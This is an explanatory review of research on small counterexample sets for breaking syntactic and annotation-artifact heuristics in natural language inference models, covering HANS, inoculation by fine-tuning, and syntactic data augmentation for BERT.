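# Small counterexample sets for breaking heuristics in natural language inference and text classification

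## Inference heuristics and the counterexamples that expose them

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a few labels to a piece of writing. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and many pick up a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives the right label for most of those examples but is not valid for the task. A counterexample is a correctly labelled training example for which the heuristic gives the wrong label. Researchers have tried to break heuristics by adding small sets of counterexamples to the training data, and much of that work concerns natural language inference.

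In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labelled "neutral"). "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" and leaves open "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". These examples come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave to about 2,500 crowdworkers for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph and wrote one new sentence for each label. The resulting dataset, SNLI, has 570,152 pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including telephone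 conversations, travel guides and fiction. Its dataset, MNLI, has 392,702 training pairs. In sentiment classification, the other task that comes up often, the classifier reads a single text, such as a film review, and marks it as positive or negative.

Researchers now usually train these classifiers in two steps, an approach that *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) made popular. The first step, pretraining, needs no labels. *BERT* pretrained a network on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding some of the words and having the network predict them. The second step, fine-tuning, adds a small output layer and continues training all the network's weights on labelled examples for the task. For NLI, the premise and hypothesis enter as a single sequence, and the network condenses them into a vector C. The new layer, a matrix W with one row per label, turns C into label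 probabilities, softmax(CWᵀ). Fine-tuning rewards the network only for giving the correct label a high probability, regardless of whether the network relies on the meaning of the two sentences or on some accident of wording.

### Why ordinary testing misses a heuristic

The standard way to test a classifier is to hold back a random part of the data and measure accuracy on it. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a heuristic, because the regularity that made the heuristic work in training is also present in the held-back data.

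Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy case in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned location. Location here is a shortcut feature, the input property that the heuristic relies on, while shape is the intended feature, the property that determines the label. Both features predict the label equally well in the training pictures, so no test set with the same layout can show which one the network learned.

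NLI models can exploit the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-and-bigram classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the correct label depends on the premise, the classifier got 67% of SNLI right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Workers tended to use "nobody", "no" or "never" when writing contradictions, and to add a purpose or a cause when writing neutral sentences. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions primed some of this, since their sample answers about two dogs contain "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* by Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently reported the same effect with a neural model, which got 69% on SNLI and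 beat the most-common-label guess on six of the ten NLI datasets they tried.

The artifacts also inflated the scores of models that were given the premise. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and a hard part, which it had labeled incorrectly. The best of three strong NLI models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part.

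More varied text helps only somewhat. On MNLI, the hypothesis-only classifier scored 53.9% on genres it had trained on and 52.3% on genres it hadn't, against about 35% for always choosing the most common label. The premises varied by genre, but the people writing the hypotheses worked from much the same instructions. Replacing those people with a language model doesn't remove the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's own evaluation data and 88% on NLI data written by GPT-4.

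A model may not use a regularity in the data, though. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that the word "never" is associated with contradiction in MNLI at an odds ratio of 2.86, but this alone doesn't show that a trained model relies on the word. The paper tests for reliance by having a language model edit a pattern out of an example while keeping the relation between the sentences, then measuring whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested this way, including lexical overlap and negation, and the closely related RoBERTa relied on six. The same procedure confirmed no such reliance in sentiment classification.

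### Three syntactic heuristics

Most later repair work targets the heuristics from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). Each is a rule for answering "entailment" based on the form of the two sentences. The last two columns show how many MNLI training pairs support and contradict each rule.

| Heuristic | The premise entails… | Premise and hypothesis on which the rule fails | Support | Contradict |
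|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made up only of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its own words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 | 58 |

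Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap, so the counts in the first row include those in the second, which include those in the third.

These heuristics are accurate on the training data. A model that answers "entailment" on every full-overlap pair in MNLI is right about 89% of the time. The 261 pairs it gets wrong make up less than 0.07% of the training set, so fixing them would barely reduce the training loss. SNLI shows a similar pattern. Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs but only 0.2% of the others.

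Even the count of 261 pairs overstates the evidence against the overlap heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get all of these right by learning to answer "contradiction" when only the premise contains a negation, while still using the overlap heuristic elsewhere. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in 3,000 of the training examples. Some are clear counterexamples, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", which doesn't entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". McCoy and colleagues conjecture that any NLI dataset collected in this way will contain few such pairs, since the scarcity doesn't seem limited to one genre.

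### HANS and the results of 2019

To test whether trained models had adopted these rules, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set, which is a test set built from cases where a suspected heuristic fails. It has 30 templates, ten for each heuristic, with 1,000 generated examples per template. Each heuristic gives the right answer in five of its ten templates and the wrong answer in the other five. For instance, one subsequence template has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V". It produces the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran", from which it doesn't follow that the actor ran.

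The supporting half matters as much as the other. Without it, a model that answered "non-entailment" to everything would look cured.

Several design choices in HANS rule out other explanations for a model's failure. The vocabulary is mostly people and things that people do to one another, so either noun could plausibly be the subject and common sense doesn't help a model identify it (HANS has no sentences like "The book read the student"). For templates that depend on how a particular verb behaves, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each of the relevant constructions. They also kept the three heuristics separate by excluding subsequences from the lexical-overlap examples and constituents from the subsequence examples. Finally, they used two labels instead of three. If the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge, and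 annotators could defend either "neutral" or "contradiction". HANS counts both as non-entailment, so chance accuracy is 50%.

They then tested four models trained on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN receives a parse tree along with the sentence. BERT was the strongest NLI model of the four. The table gives their 2019 accuracies in per cent.

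| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, overlap rule fails | HANS, subsequence rule fails | HANS, constituent rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Nine of the twelve HANS figures are below 10%. On the other half of HANS, where the heuristics happen to be right, every model scored between 93% and 100%. So the models weren't confused by odd sentences. Confusion would have put them near 50% on both halves, and they were answering "entailment" almost every time. (This is also why a single HANS score is a poor summary. BERT's average over the six parts is about 55%, which looks like guessing and isn't.)

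BERT's accuracy varied by sentence type. It got 39% on examples like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", paired with the hypothesis that the actor saw the doctor. It got 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object. For example, it inferred from "The judge called the lawyer" that the lawyer called the judge.

People find HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors don't suggest that they rely on word overlap. Ninety-five crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, and three linguists who hadn't seen the dataset before averaged 97%. The crowdworker average is, if anything, too high, because McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 participants who missed a control question. The crowdworkers were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed ones, whereas anyone relying on word overlap would do much better on the entailed pairs.

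### Whether the data or the model is at fault

A model might fail on HANS because it can't represent the difference between "the judge called the lawyer" and "the lawyer called the judge", or because it could fit its training data without using that difference. A few extra examples could plausibly fix only the second problem.

McCoy and colleagues make a good argument that BERT's failure is mainly due to the data. Earlier work had found BERT strong at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires at least telling the subject from the object. Fine-tuning on a dataset as small as MNLI is unlikely to have erased this ability. BERT probably still had the information, but the examples in MNLI didn't show how it was relevant to inference. The argument doesn't apply to DA, which has no access to word order and so can't tell a sentence from one with its subject and object swapped, whatever data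 it trains on.

The 0% comes from only one training run, and results can vary widely between runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the subject/object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Models with the same MNLI score can therefore differ greatly, by chance, in how much they rely on overlap. Comparing one run before a repair with one run after it is very weak evidence that the repair worked.

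BERT still did poorly across the hundred runs. Over all the cases where the heuristics fail, mean accuracy was 28% for lexical overlap, 13% for constituent and 5% for subsequence, and the best of the hundred models reached only 14% on the subsequence cases. The number of counterexamples in MNLI follows the same order. Because the heuristics are nested, we can count each pair under the narrowest rule it contradicts, which gives 189 pairs for lexical overlap, 58 for constituent and 14 for subsequence. We would expect this pattern if a shortage of counterexamples caused the errors, but three points make a weak trend, and the subsequence templates may simply be harder (some of them mislead human readers too).

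All of these scores come from models of that period, including a BERT with 110 million parameters, and they don't predict how today's large language models would perform. But they made the obvious remedy, training on counterexamples, look promising. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the failure on HANS disappeared. However, they added 30,000 examples, which is a lot to write by hand, and these had the same thirty structures as the test. That left open how few counterexamples would be enough and whether the gain would extend to sentences unlike the added ones. A third, newer question is what the answers imply for someone fine-tuning a large language model.

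## Testing whether a few examples can repair the failure

McCoy and colleagues argued from indirect evidence that MNLI caused most of BERT's failure on HANS. A more direct check is to train the model further on a few examples from the challenge set and see whether it recovers.

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) turned this check into a standard procedure. The name is an analogy in which the challenge examples are a small dose of a pathogen.

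### How inoculation works

The procedure needs a model trained on an original dataset, such as MNLI, and a challenge set split into a small training part and a test part.

1. Score the model on the original test set and the challenge test set. The difference is the performance gap.
2. Draw samples of increasing size from the challenge training part, each containing all the smaller ones. A sample of 100 examples, for instance, includes the 5 examples of a smaller sample.
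3. For each sample, continue training the model on those examples alone, trying several learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights).
4. Stop when accuracy on the original dataset's development set, a held-out part used for tuning, has not improved for five passes through the training examples. This uses up no extra challenge examples and guards against the model forgetting the original task completely.
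5. Score the model on both test sets again.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- **The gap closes and the original score holds.** The model was able to learn the cases, and the original dataset probably lacked variety.
- **Neither score changes.** Liu and colleagues take this as a weakness of the model family.
- **The original score falls**, whatever happens on the challenge set. The new examples conflict with the old ones in some way. The two datasets may have different proportions of each label, for example, or one may contain artifacts that the other lacks.

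Results can also fall in between, and the data and the model can both be at fault.

The procedure needs reasonably balanced labels in the challenge examples. If nearly all of them have the same label, the model can learn to give that label every time, which raises its challenge score but sharply lowers its score on the original data. Liu and colleagues left out a challenge set about antonyms for this reason, since all its examples were contradictions.

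### Results on six challenge sets

Five of the six sets came from the NLI "stress tests" that Naik and colleagues published in 2018. Liu and colleagues used them to test two MNLI-trained models from the HANS tests, ESIM and DA.

| Challenge set | What is unusual about its pairs | Challenge gap | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis | Closes | Holds |
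| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis | Closes | Holds |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Remains | Holds |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise | Remains | Holds |
| Numerical reasoning | Statements about quantities | Closes | Falls |

ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, to close over 90% of the gap on the word overlap and negation sets. The repair was easy because every hypothesis in each of these sets ends in the same few words, so the model only had to learn to ignore a fixed phrase.

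The word-overlap set doesn't test the lexical-overlap heuristic in HANS, despite its name. McCoy and colleagues point out that its added phrase, "and true is true", lowers the overlap between the two sentences. A model can learn to ignore that phrase and still infer from "The judge called the lawyer" that the lawyer called the judge.

The two sets on which repair failed are harder to interpret. On spelling errors, a version of ESIM that also read each word letter by letter showed a similar trend, so failing to recognise the misspelled words wasn't ESIM's only problem. On length mismatch, ESIM started only 2.5 points below its original score, which left little to repair. The samples also stopped at 1,000 examples, and a model that fails with that many might succeed with 10,000.

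On numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap for ESIM and 750 did so for DA. It seems unlikely that either model learned arithmetic from so little data, and Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation. The set has 7,596 pairs, divided equally among the three labels. Three rules, applied in order, get 82% of them right:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" (right on all 1,235 of these pairs).
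2. If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral" (right on 2,532 of 2,664).
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment" (right on 2,466 of 3,697).

None of these rules depends on the numbers in a pair. They would also do badly on ordinary MNLI pairs, most of which don't involve quantities and would be labeled contradictions. If the models learned similar rules, that would explain why their scores on the original data fell.

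The sixth set, Adversarial SQuAD, comes from reading comprehension, where a model answers a question about a paragraph. Jia and Liang built it in 2017 by adding a distractor to each paragraph. The distractor is a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't change the answer. Training on 400 of these examples closed just over 60% of the gap for a model called BiDAF, but lowered its performance on the original data by 7%. Another model, QANet, showed the same trend. The distractor always comes last, so a model can improve by ignoring the last sentence, as Jia and Liang had already seen models do. In an ordinary paragraph, that sentence may contain the answer.

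### When the original score falls

How much the original score falls also depends on how researchers choose which trained model to report. For each sample size, Liu and colleagues reported results for the learning rate that gave the best challenge score. This can favour a learning rate that overwrites much of what the model learned before.

Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, proposed "lossless inoculation". For each number of training examples, they trained several versions of the model with different settings and kept the one with the highest average score across the challenge set and the original task. They used between 50 and 3,000 examples from each of eight generated challenge sets. Six sets covered basic logic, such as conditionals and counting, and two covered inferences from swapping one word for a broader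 or narrower one ("All dogs danced" entails "All poodles danced"). The table gives percentage accuracy after inoculation.

| Model | Logic sets | Word-swap sets | Change on MNLI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0 | 97.8 | −1.3 |
| ESIM | 86.4 | 96.5 | −5.9 |
| DA | 71.7 | 93.5 | −6.7 |

Before inoculation, BERT had scored 47.3% on the logic sets and 62.8% on the others. So a repair using the same challenge data can look harmless with one model and damaging with another. Richardson and colleagues think DA has particular trouble with comparatives ("John is taller than Gordon") because it is insensitive to word order, which more examples can't fix. BERT's small loss is a best case, because it came from a careful search over settings. Models that didn't have the best average score were often prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier task during later training.

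Even a stronger pretrained model can do worse than this. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) inoculated RoBERTa-large on INFOTABS, an NLI dataset whose premises are tables of facts from Wikipedia, such as the release date and length of an album. They made challenge examples by editing either the hypothesis (for example, changing "46 minutes" to "56 minutes") or the table, so that it no longer matched the real world. The results table shows accuracy in per cent on the standard test set and on edited test examples whose correct label had flipped.

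| Fine-tuning examples | Hypothesis edits: standard test | Hypothesis edits: flipped cases | Table edits: standard test | Table edits: flipped cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.9 | 51.5 | 74.9 | 44.0 |
| 100 | 67.4 | 57.9 | 69.7 | 50.4 |
| 200 | 67.3 | 57.5 | 69.9 | 50.6 |
| 300 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 67.3 | 52.1 |

Most of the gain and most of the damage came with the first 100 examples. The repair looked much better on edited versions of RoBERTa's own training examples, where accuracy on the flipped cases rose from 53.9% to 79.3% with 100 hypothesis edits. That was a gain of 25 points, compared with 6 on the test examples.

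Gupta and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa relied on artifacts in the original data that didn't hold in the edited data. Label balance may also have contributed, because they left neutral examples out of both kinds of edit. With hypothesis edits, accuracy barely changed on the unedited versions of the test examples, none of which were neutral (68.9% to 68.1%), but it fell by more than seven points on the full test set. Much of that loss was therefore probably on neutral examples. Label balance can't fully explain the results for table edits, where accuracy on the unedited versions also fell, from 72.0% to 66.1%.

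### Adding HANS-like examples to MNLI

In their work on HANS, McCoy and colleagues mixed 30,000 HANS-like examples into MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, and trained each model again on the mixture. This is augmentation, whereas inoculation continues training a finished model. The added examples used the same thirty constructions as HANS but none of its sentence pairs.

BERT and ESIM then scored at least 99% on every part of HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90%. DA still classified only 26% of the cases where the lexical-overlap heuristic fails correctly, as we'd expect from a model that ignores word order. On MNLI itself, BERT and ESIM each gained 0.3 points, while SPINN lost 3.1 and DA lost 6.4.

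The models might have memorised the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, each time leaving six of the thirty constructions out of the added data and testing on those six. Some of BERT's results, in per cent, are below.

| Construction left out | Premise and hypothesis | Correct label | MNLI only | With the other HANS-like examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject/object swap | "The senators mentioned the artist." / "The artist mentioned the senators." | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
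| Relative clause on subject | "The lawyer that thanked the judge saw the artist." / "The judge saw the artist." | Non-entailment | 1 | 93 |
| Adverb | "Probably the artists saw the authors." / "The artists saw the authors." | Non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists." / "The presidents saw the tourists." | Non-entailment | 39 | 8 |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | Non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
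| Passive | "The authors were supported by the tourists." / "The tourists supported the authors." | Entailment | 100 | 0 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. The jump on subject/object swaps probably isn't due to chance, because the best of the hundred ordinary BERT runs described earlier reached only 66% on them. BERT had learned something about word order from other constructions and applied it to a new one.

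The entailed passives went the other way. BERT had got all of them right before the augmentation and got none right after it. The added data still contained passives, but only non-entailed ones, and McCoy and colleagues suspect that BERT learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive. In another run, the added data contained only entailed passives, and BERT got every non-entailed one wrong. (It had been getting those wrong anyway, so this second result is less telling.)

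A high score on one label can also mislead. BERT was tested on two kinds of sentences that had been left out of the added training examples. It labeled nearly all of them "non-entailment", so it scored 100% on sentences like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which don't entail that the senators ran, but 3% on sentences like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", which do entail that the banker ran.

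McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparatives that Dasgupta and colleagues had published in 2018. A typical case swaps the two things compared, as in "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" and "the dog is not more nasty than the cat", usually with extra description attached to each animal. HANS has no comparatives, its vocabulary is different and its sentences are more plausible. After training on all thirty HANS constructions, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. It stayed at 100% on the entailed pairs, so BERT hadn't just become more inclined to answer "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues think the short sentences gained more because most sentences in HANS are short. (Augmentation with sentences unlike the challenge set is a stricter test of the same question.)

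### Learning the task or learning the templates

If the test examples come from the same templates as the training examples, a model can do well by learning either the task or the templates. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) raised this objection to inoculation in *Diversify Your Datasets* and built data in which the training and test examples could differ in one chosen respect at a time.

One of their datasets concerned numbers. If a premise puts 3 apples on a table, for example, it follows that the table holds more than 2. A BERT model trained on MNLI seemed to learn this kind of inference after about 10,000 examples, even though no sentence template appeared in both the training and the test data. The usual interpretation of inoculation would be that MNLI had a gap and the new examples filled it.

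Rozen and colleagues then trained the model only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new examples with numbers in that range, but stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples, and more data didn't seem to help. They suspect that BERT mostly memorised which number in a pair was larger. Testing on held-out templates had not exposed this, because the training and test numbers came from the same range.

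Their other dataset paired sentences like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". BERT handled verbs that it hadn't seen in the added examples well. Sentence complexity mattered more, and a model trained on simple sentences did worse on complex ones than a model trained on complex sentences. In the number examples, complexity made little difference. It would have been hard to predict which kind of variety each set of examples needed.

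*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) builds a stricter split into inoculation. Each example in its dataset, MoNLI, pairs a sentence with a copy in which one noun is replaced by a broader or narrower one. Holding flowers entails holding plants, but negation reverses this, so "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". BERT trained on SNLI scored 94.4% on the pairs without negation and 2.2% on the pairs with it, almost as if it were ignoring "not".

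A shortage of examples with a negation in both sentences doesn't seem to explain the failure. SNLI has only 38, but adding MNLI, which has about 18,000, changed almost nothing. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the MNLI pairs may not involve the kind of reasoning that MoNLI tests. If so, many examples that merely contain a negation cannot replace examples in which the negation reverses the inference.

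They then fine-tuned the models on some of the negated pairs and tested them on others, with no swapped word appearing in both groups. BERT reached 90.0% on the test pairs, and its SNLI score barely changed, from 90.8% to 90.5%. ESIM reached 96.2% on the test pairs, but its SNLI score fell from 87.9% to 56.9%.

Every fine-tuning example contained "not", so a model could also have fitted them by learning to reverse the relation between the two words whether or not a sentence contained a negation. That model would get many ordinary SNLI pairs wrong, such as those in which "dogs" in the premise becomes "animals" in the hypothesis. BERT's steady SNLI score is therefore good evidence that it learned something better, while the sharp drop in ESIM's score is consistent with the cruder rule.

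Geiger and colleagues still call this kind of evidence weak, because correct answers to new examples don't show how a model reached them. They then altered BERT's internal representations and observed how its answers changed. On large subsets of MoNLI, the answers changed as they would if BERT first worked out the relation between the two words and then reversed it when the sentence contained "not".

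## Generating counterexamples by syntactic rule

In most of the repairs so far, the added examples came from the challenge set itself or from templates much like it, so a high score could mean that the model had learned the templates. A program can instead take ordinary sentences from the training corpus and change them by a grammatical rule, such as swapping the subject and the object. The new examples keep the vocabulary and variety of the original data.

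Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* to find out why BERT fails on HANS. They considered two explanations. Under the representational inadequacy hypothesis, BERT never learned the syntactic information that HANS requires during pretraining. Under the missed connection hypothesis, BERT has this information but doesn't use it, because MNLI has so few examples that show how syntax matters to inference.

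The two hypotheses make different predictions about set size and transfer. If BERT already represents the relevant syntax but doesn't use it for the task, a few examples of one construction should be enough for it to start doing so, and accuracy should rise on other constructions too. If BERT lacks the syntax, it has to learn each construction from scratch. That would take more examples, and learning one construction would do little for accuracy on the others. Both hypotheses can be right, since BERT may represent the syntax of some constructions and not others.

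### From one MNLI pair to a set of counterexamples

The program searched MNLI's parse trees for sentences with a simple subject, verb and object. It skipped sentences whose subject or object was a personal pronoun, sentences whose main verb was "be" or "have", and the telephone conversations, which were noisier than the other genres. It then applied either inversion, which swaps the subject and object and usually changes the meaning, or passivization, which puts the sentence in the passive and keeps the meaning the same.

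For each rule, the program could build a pair by keeping the original premise and changing only the hypothesis, or by discarding the premise and pairing the hypothesis with a transformed version of itself. The table shows the results for an MNLI pair in which "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" entails "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos".

| Rule | Pairing | New premise | New hypothesis | Label |
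|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | Original premise | The old premise | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection. | Non-entailment |
| Inversion | Transformed hypothesis | The old hypothesis | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection. | Non-entailment |
| Passivization | Original premise | The old premise | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection. | Entailment |
| Passivization | Transformed hypothesis | The old hypothesis | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection. | Entailment |
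| Passivization | Transformed hypothesis | The old hypothesis | This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos. | Non-entailment |

Only the second row is a strict counterexample to the lexical-overlap heuristic. Its two sentences have the same words apart from the verb ending, so the heuristic wrongly predicts entailment. In the first row, "contain" has no match in the premise, so the heuristic doesn't quite apply. The transformed-hypothesis pairing also needs no labelled NLI data, since it can use any text with suitable sentences.

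Min and colleagues did not try to keep the sentences natural, and inversion turned "The carriage made a lot of noise" into "A lot of noise made the carriage". Some labels were also wrong because the program marked every inverted sentence "neutral", even though "The buyer met the seller", for example, probably implies "The seller met the buyer".

They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 examples. The largest size, about 0.3% of the training set, was all that MNLI could supply for inversion with the original premise. They added each set to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT on the mixture with five random seeds, or fifteen for the most successful rule, and compared the results with the hundred ordinary BERT runs described earlier. As a control, they made another set in which the program shuffled the words of both sentences and assigned a label at random, to test whether scrambled text alone could teach BERT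 that word order matters.

### Inversion compared with the other rules

The table shows mean accuracy, in per cent, on the HANS cases where the lexical-overlap heuristic fails. BERT scored 28% on them without added examples.

| Added examples | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Inversion, original premise | 7 | 40 | 44 |
| Passivization, transformed hypothesis | 41 | 43 | 31 |
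| Passivization, original premise | 23 | 35 | 54 |
| Both rules, transformed hypothesis | 32 | 64 | 71 |
| Both rules, original premise | 42 | 25 | 36 |
| Shuffled words | 26 | 19 | 35 |

Inversion with the transformed hypothesis did best, and the first 405 examples produced most of the gain. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at about 84% whatever the program added, so the odd sentences and wrong labels did not visibly reduce it. Shuffling gave no reliable improvement, so BERT needed examples in which word order determined the label.

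The scores in several rows rise and fall as the set grows, which isn't surprising with five runs of a model whose HANS scores vary so much by chance. Min and colleagues report that the differences they discuss are statistically significant. But they drew each set of examples only once, so their tests account for chance variation in training but not in which sentences the program picked.

### Where accuracy rose and where it fell

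The rise from 28% to 73% applies only to cases where the right answer is "non-entailment". On the overlap cases where the heuristic is right, accuracy fell from 96% to 77%. Across all of HANS, accuracy rose from 57% to 62%.

The next table breaks down the overlap cases for the best rule. The second column shows whether the hypothesis words appear in the same order as in the premise.

| Premise and hypothesis | Same order? | No added examples | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
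|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct label: non-entailment** | | | | | |
| "The senators mentioned the artist." / "The artist mentioned the senators." | No | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." / "The doctors saw the manager." | No | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw." / "The banker called the tourists." | No | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
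| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists." / "The presidents saw the tourists." | No | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | Yes | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| **Correct label: entailment** | | | | | |
| "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager." / "The judges saw the athlete." | No | 98 | 94 | 74 | 76 |
| "The tourists by the actor called the authors." / "The tourists called the authors." | Yes | 100 | 98 | 85 | 86 |
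| "The actors that danced encouraged the author." / "The actors encouraged the author." | Yes | 99 | 98 | 89 | 89 |
| "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors." / "The secretaries saw the actors." | Yes | 83 | 78 | 68 | 66 |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists." / "The tourists supported the authors." | No | 100 | 99 | 67 | 67 |

With 101 added training examples, BERT got about half of the subject/object swaps right, and with 405 it got all of them right. The added examples used the same construction with different vocabulary. The gains on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions are more interesting, because none of the added examples targeted those constructions. Min and colleagues take these gains as support for the missed connection hypothesis. A few hundred examples of one construction seem too few to have taught BERT the grammar of three others.

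The gains were much smaller for the other two heuristics in HANS. With 1,215 examples, accuracy on the cases where the heuristic fails rose from 5% to 23% for subsequence and from 13% to 18% for constituent. Accuracy rose much more, from 2% to 50%, on one subsequence construction, which has premises like "The managers heard the secretary resigned". That sentence doesn't imply that the managers heard the secretary.

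### Did BERT learn syntax or a bias?

Every inversion example pairs two sentences that contain the same words, and all the examples are labeled "non-entailment". BERT could therefore fit them without using syntax, by answering "non-entailment" more often when word overlap is high.

Such a bias would raise accuracy where the heuristic fails and lower it where the heuristic is right. The subsequence results are close to this pattern. Accuracy rose by 18 points on the half where the heuristic fails and fell by 14 on the half where it is right, so the average only rose from 52% to 54%. I would therefore not count the subsequence gain as evidence of transfer.

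Average accuracy on the lexical-overlap cases rose from 62% to 75%, which suggests more than a bias towards "non-entailment" but isn't conclusive. BERT may already have given the non-entailed pairs a somewhat lower probability of entailment, while still labelling most of them "entailment". A general shift towards "non-entailment" would then change its answer on many of those pairs and on few of the entailed ones. Checking BERT's label probabilities could rule this out, which accuracy alone can't do.

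A uniform shift toward "non-entailment" on overlapping sentence pairs still can't explain everything in the table, since it should have affected the subject/object swaps and the entailed conjunctions similarly. After augmentation, the share that BERT labeled "non-entailment" rose from 19% to 100% for the swaps, but only from 17% to 34% for the conjunctions.

A better rival explanation is that BERT may have learned to treat rearranged words as a sign of non-entailment. This predicts large gains on the four non-entailed constructions that change the word order, and little gain on non-entailed passives, subsequences and constituents, where the hypothesis keeps the order of the premise. It also predicts losses on entailed pairs whose words move. The results roughly match these predictions. But if BERT relied only on this rule, it would get nearly all the entailed passives wrong, and it still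 got 67% of them right.

The relative clauses are also hard to explain this way. Both "The judges saw the athlete" and "The banker called the tourists" rearrange words from their premises, but only the first follows from its premise. With 1,215 added examples, BERT answered "entailment" for 76% of pairs like the first and 17% of pairs like the second. BERT partly made this distinction before augmentation (98% and 67%), but the gap almost doubled. This is probably the paper's best evidence that augmentation led BERT to use syntactic knowledge it already had, and it suggests that BERT combined this knowledge with a cruder sensitivity to word order.

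### Why passives were different

Accuracy on non-entailed passives never rose above 29%, and it fell back to 13% with the largest set of counterexamples. Min and colleagues suggest that the cause may be representational inadequacy, meaning that pretraining may have left BERT with too weak a representation of the passive for a small set of counterexamples to help.

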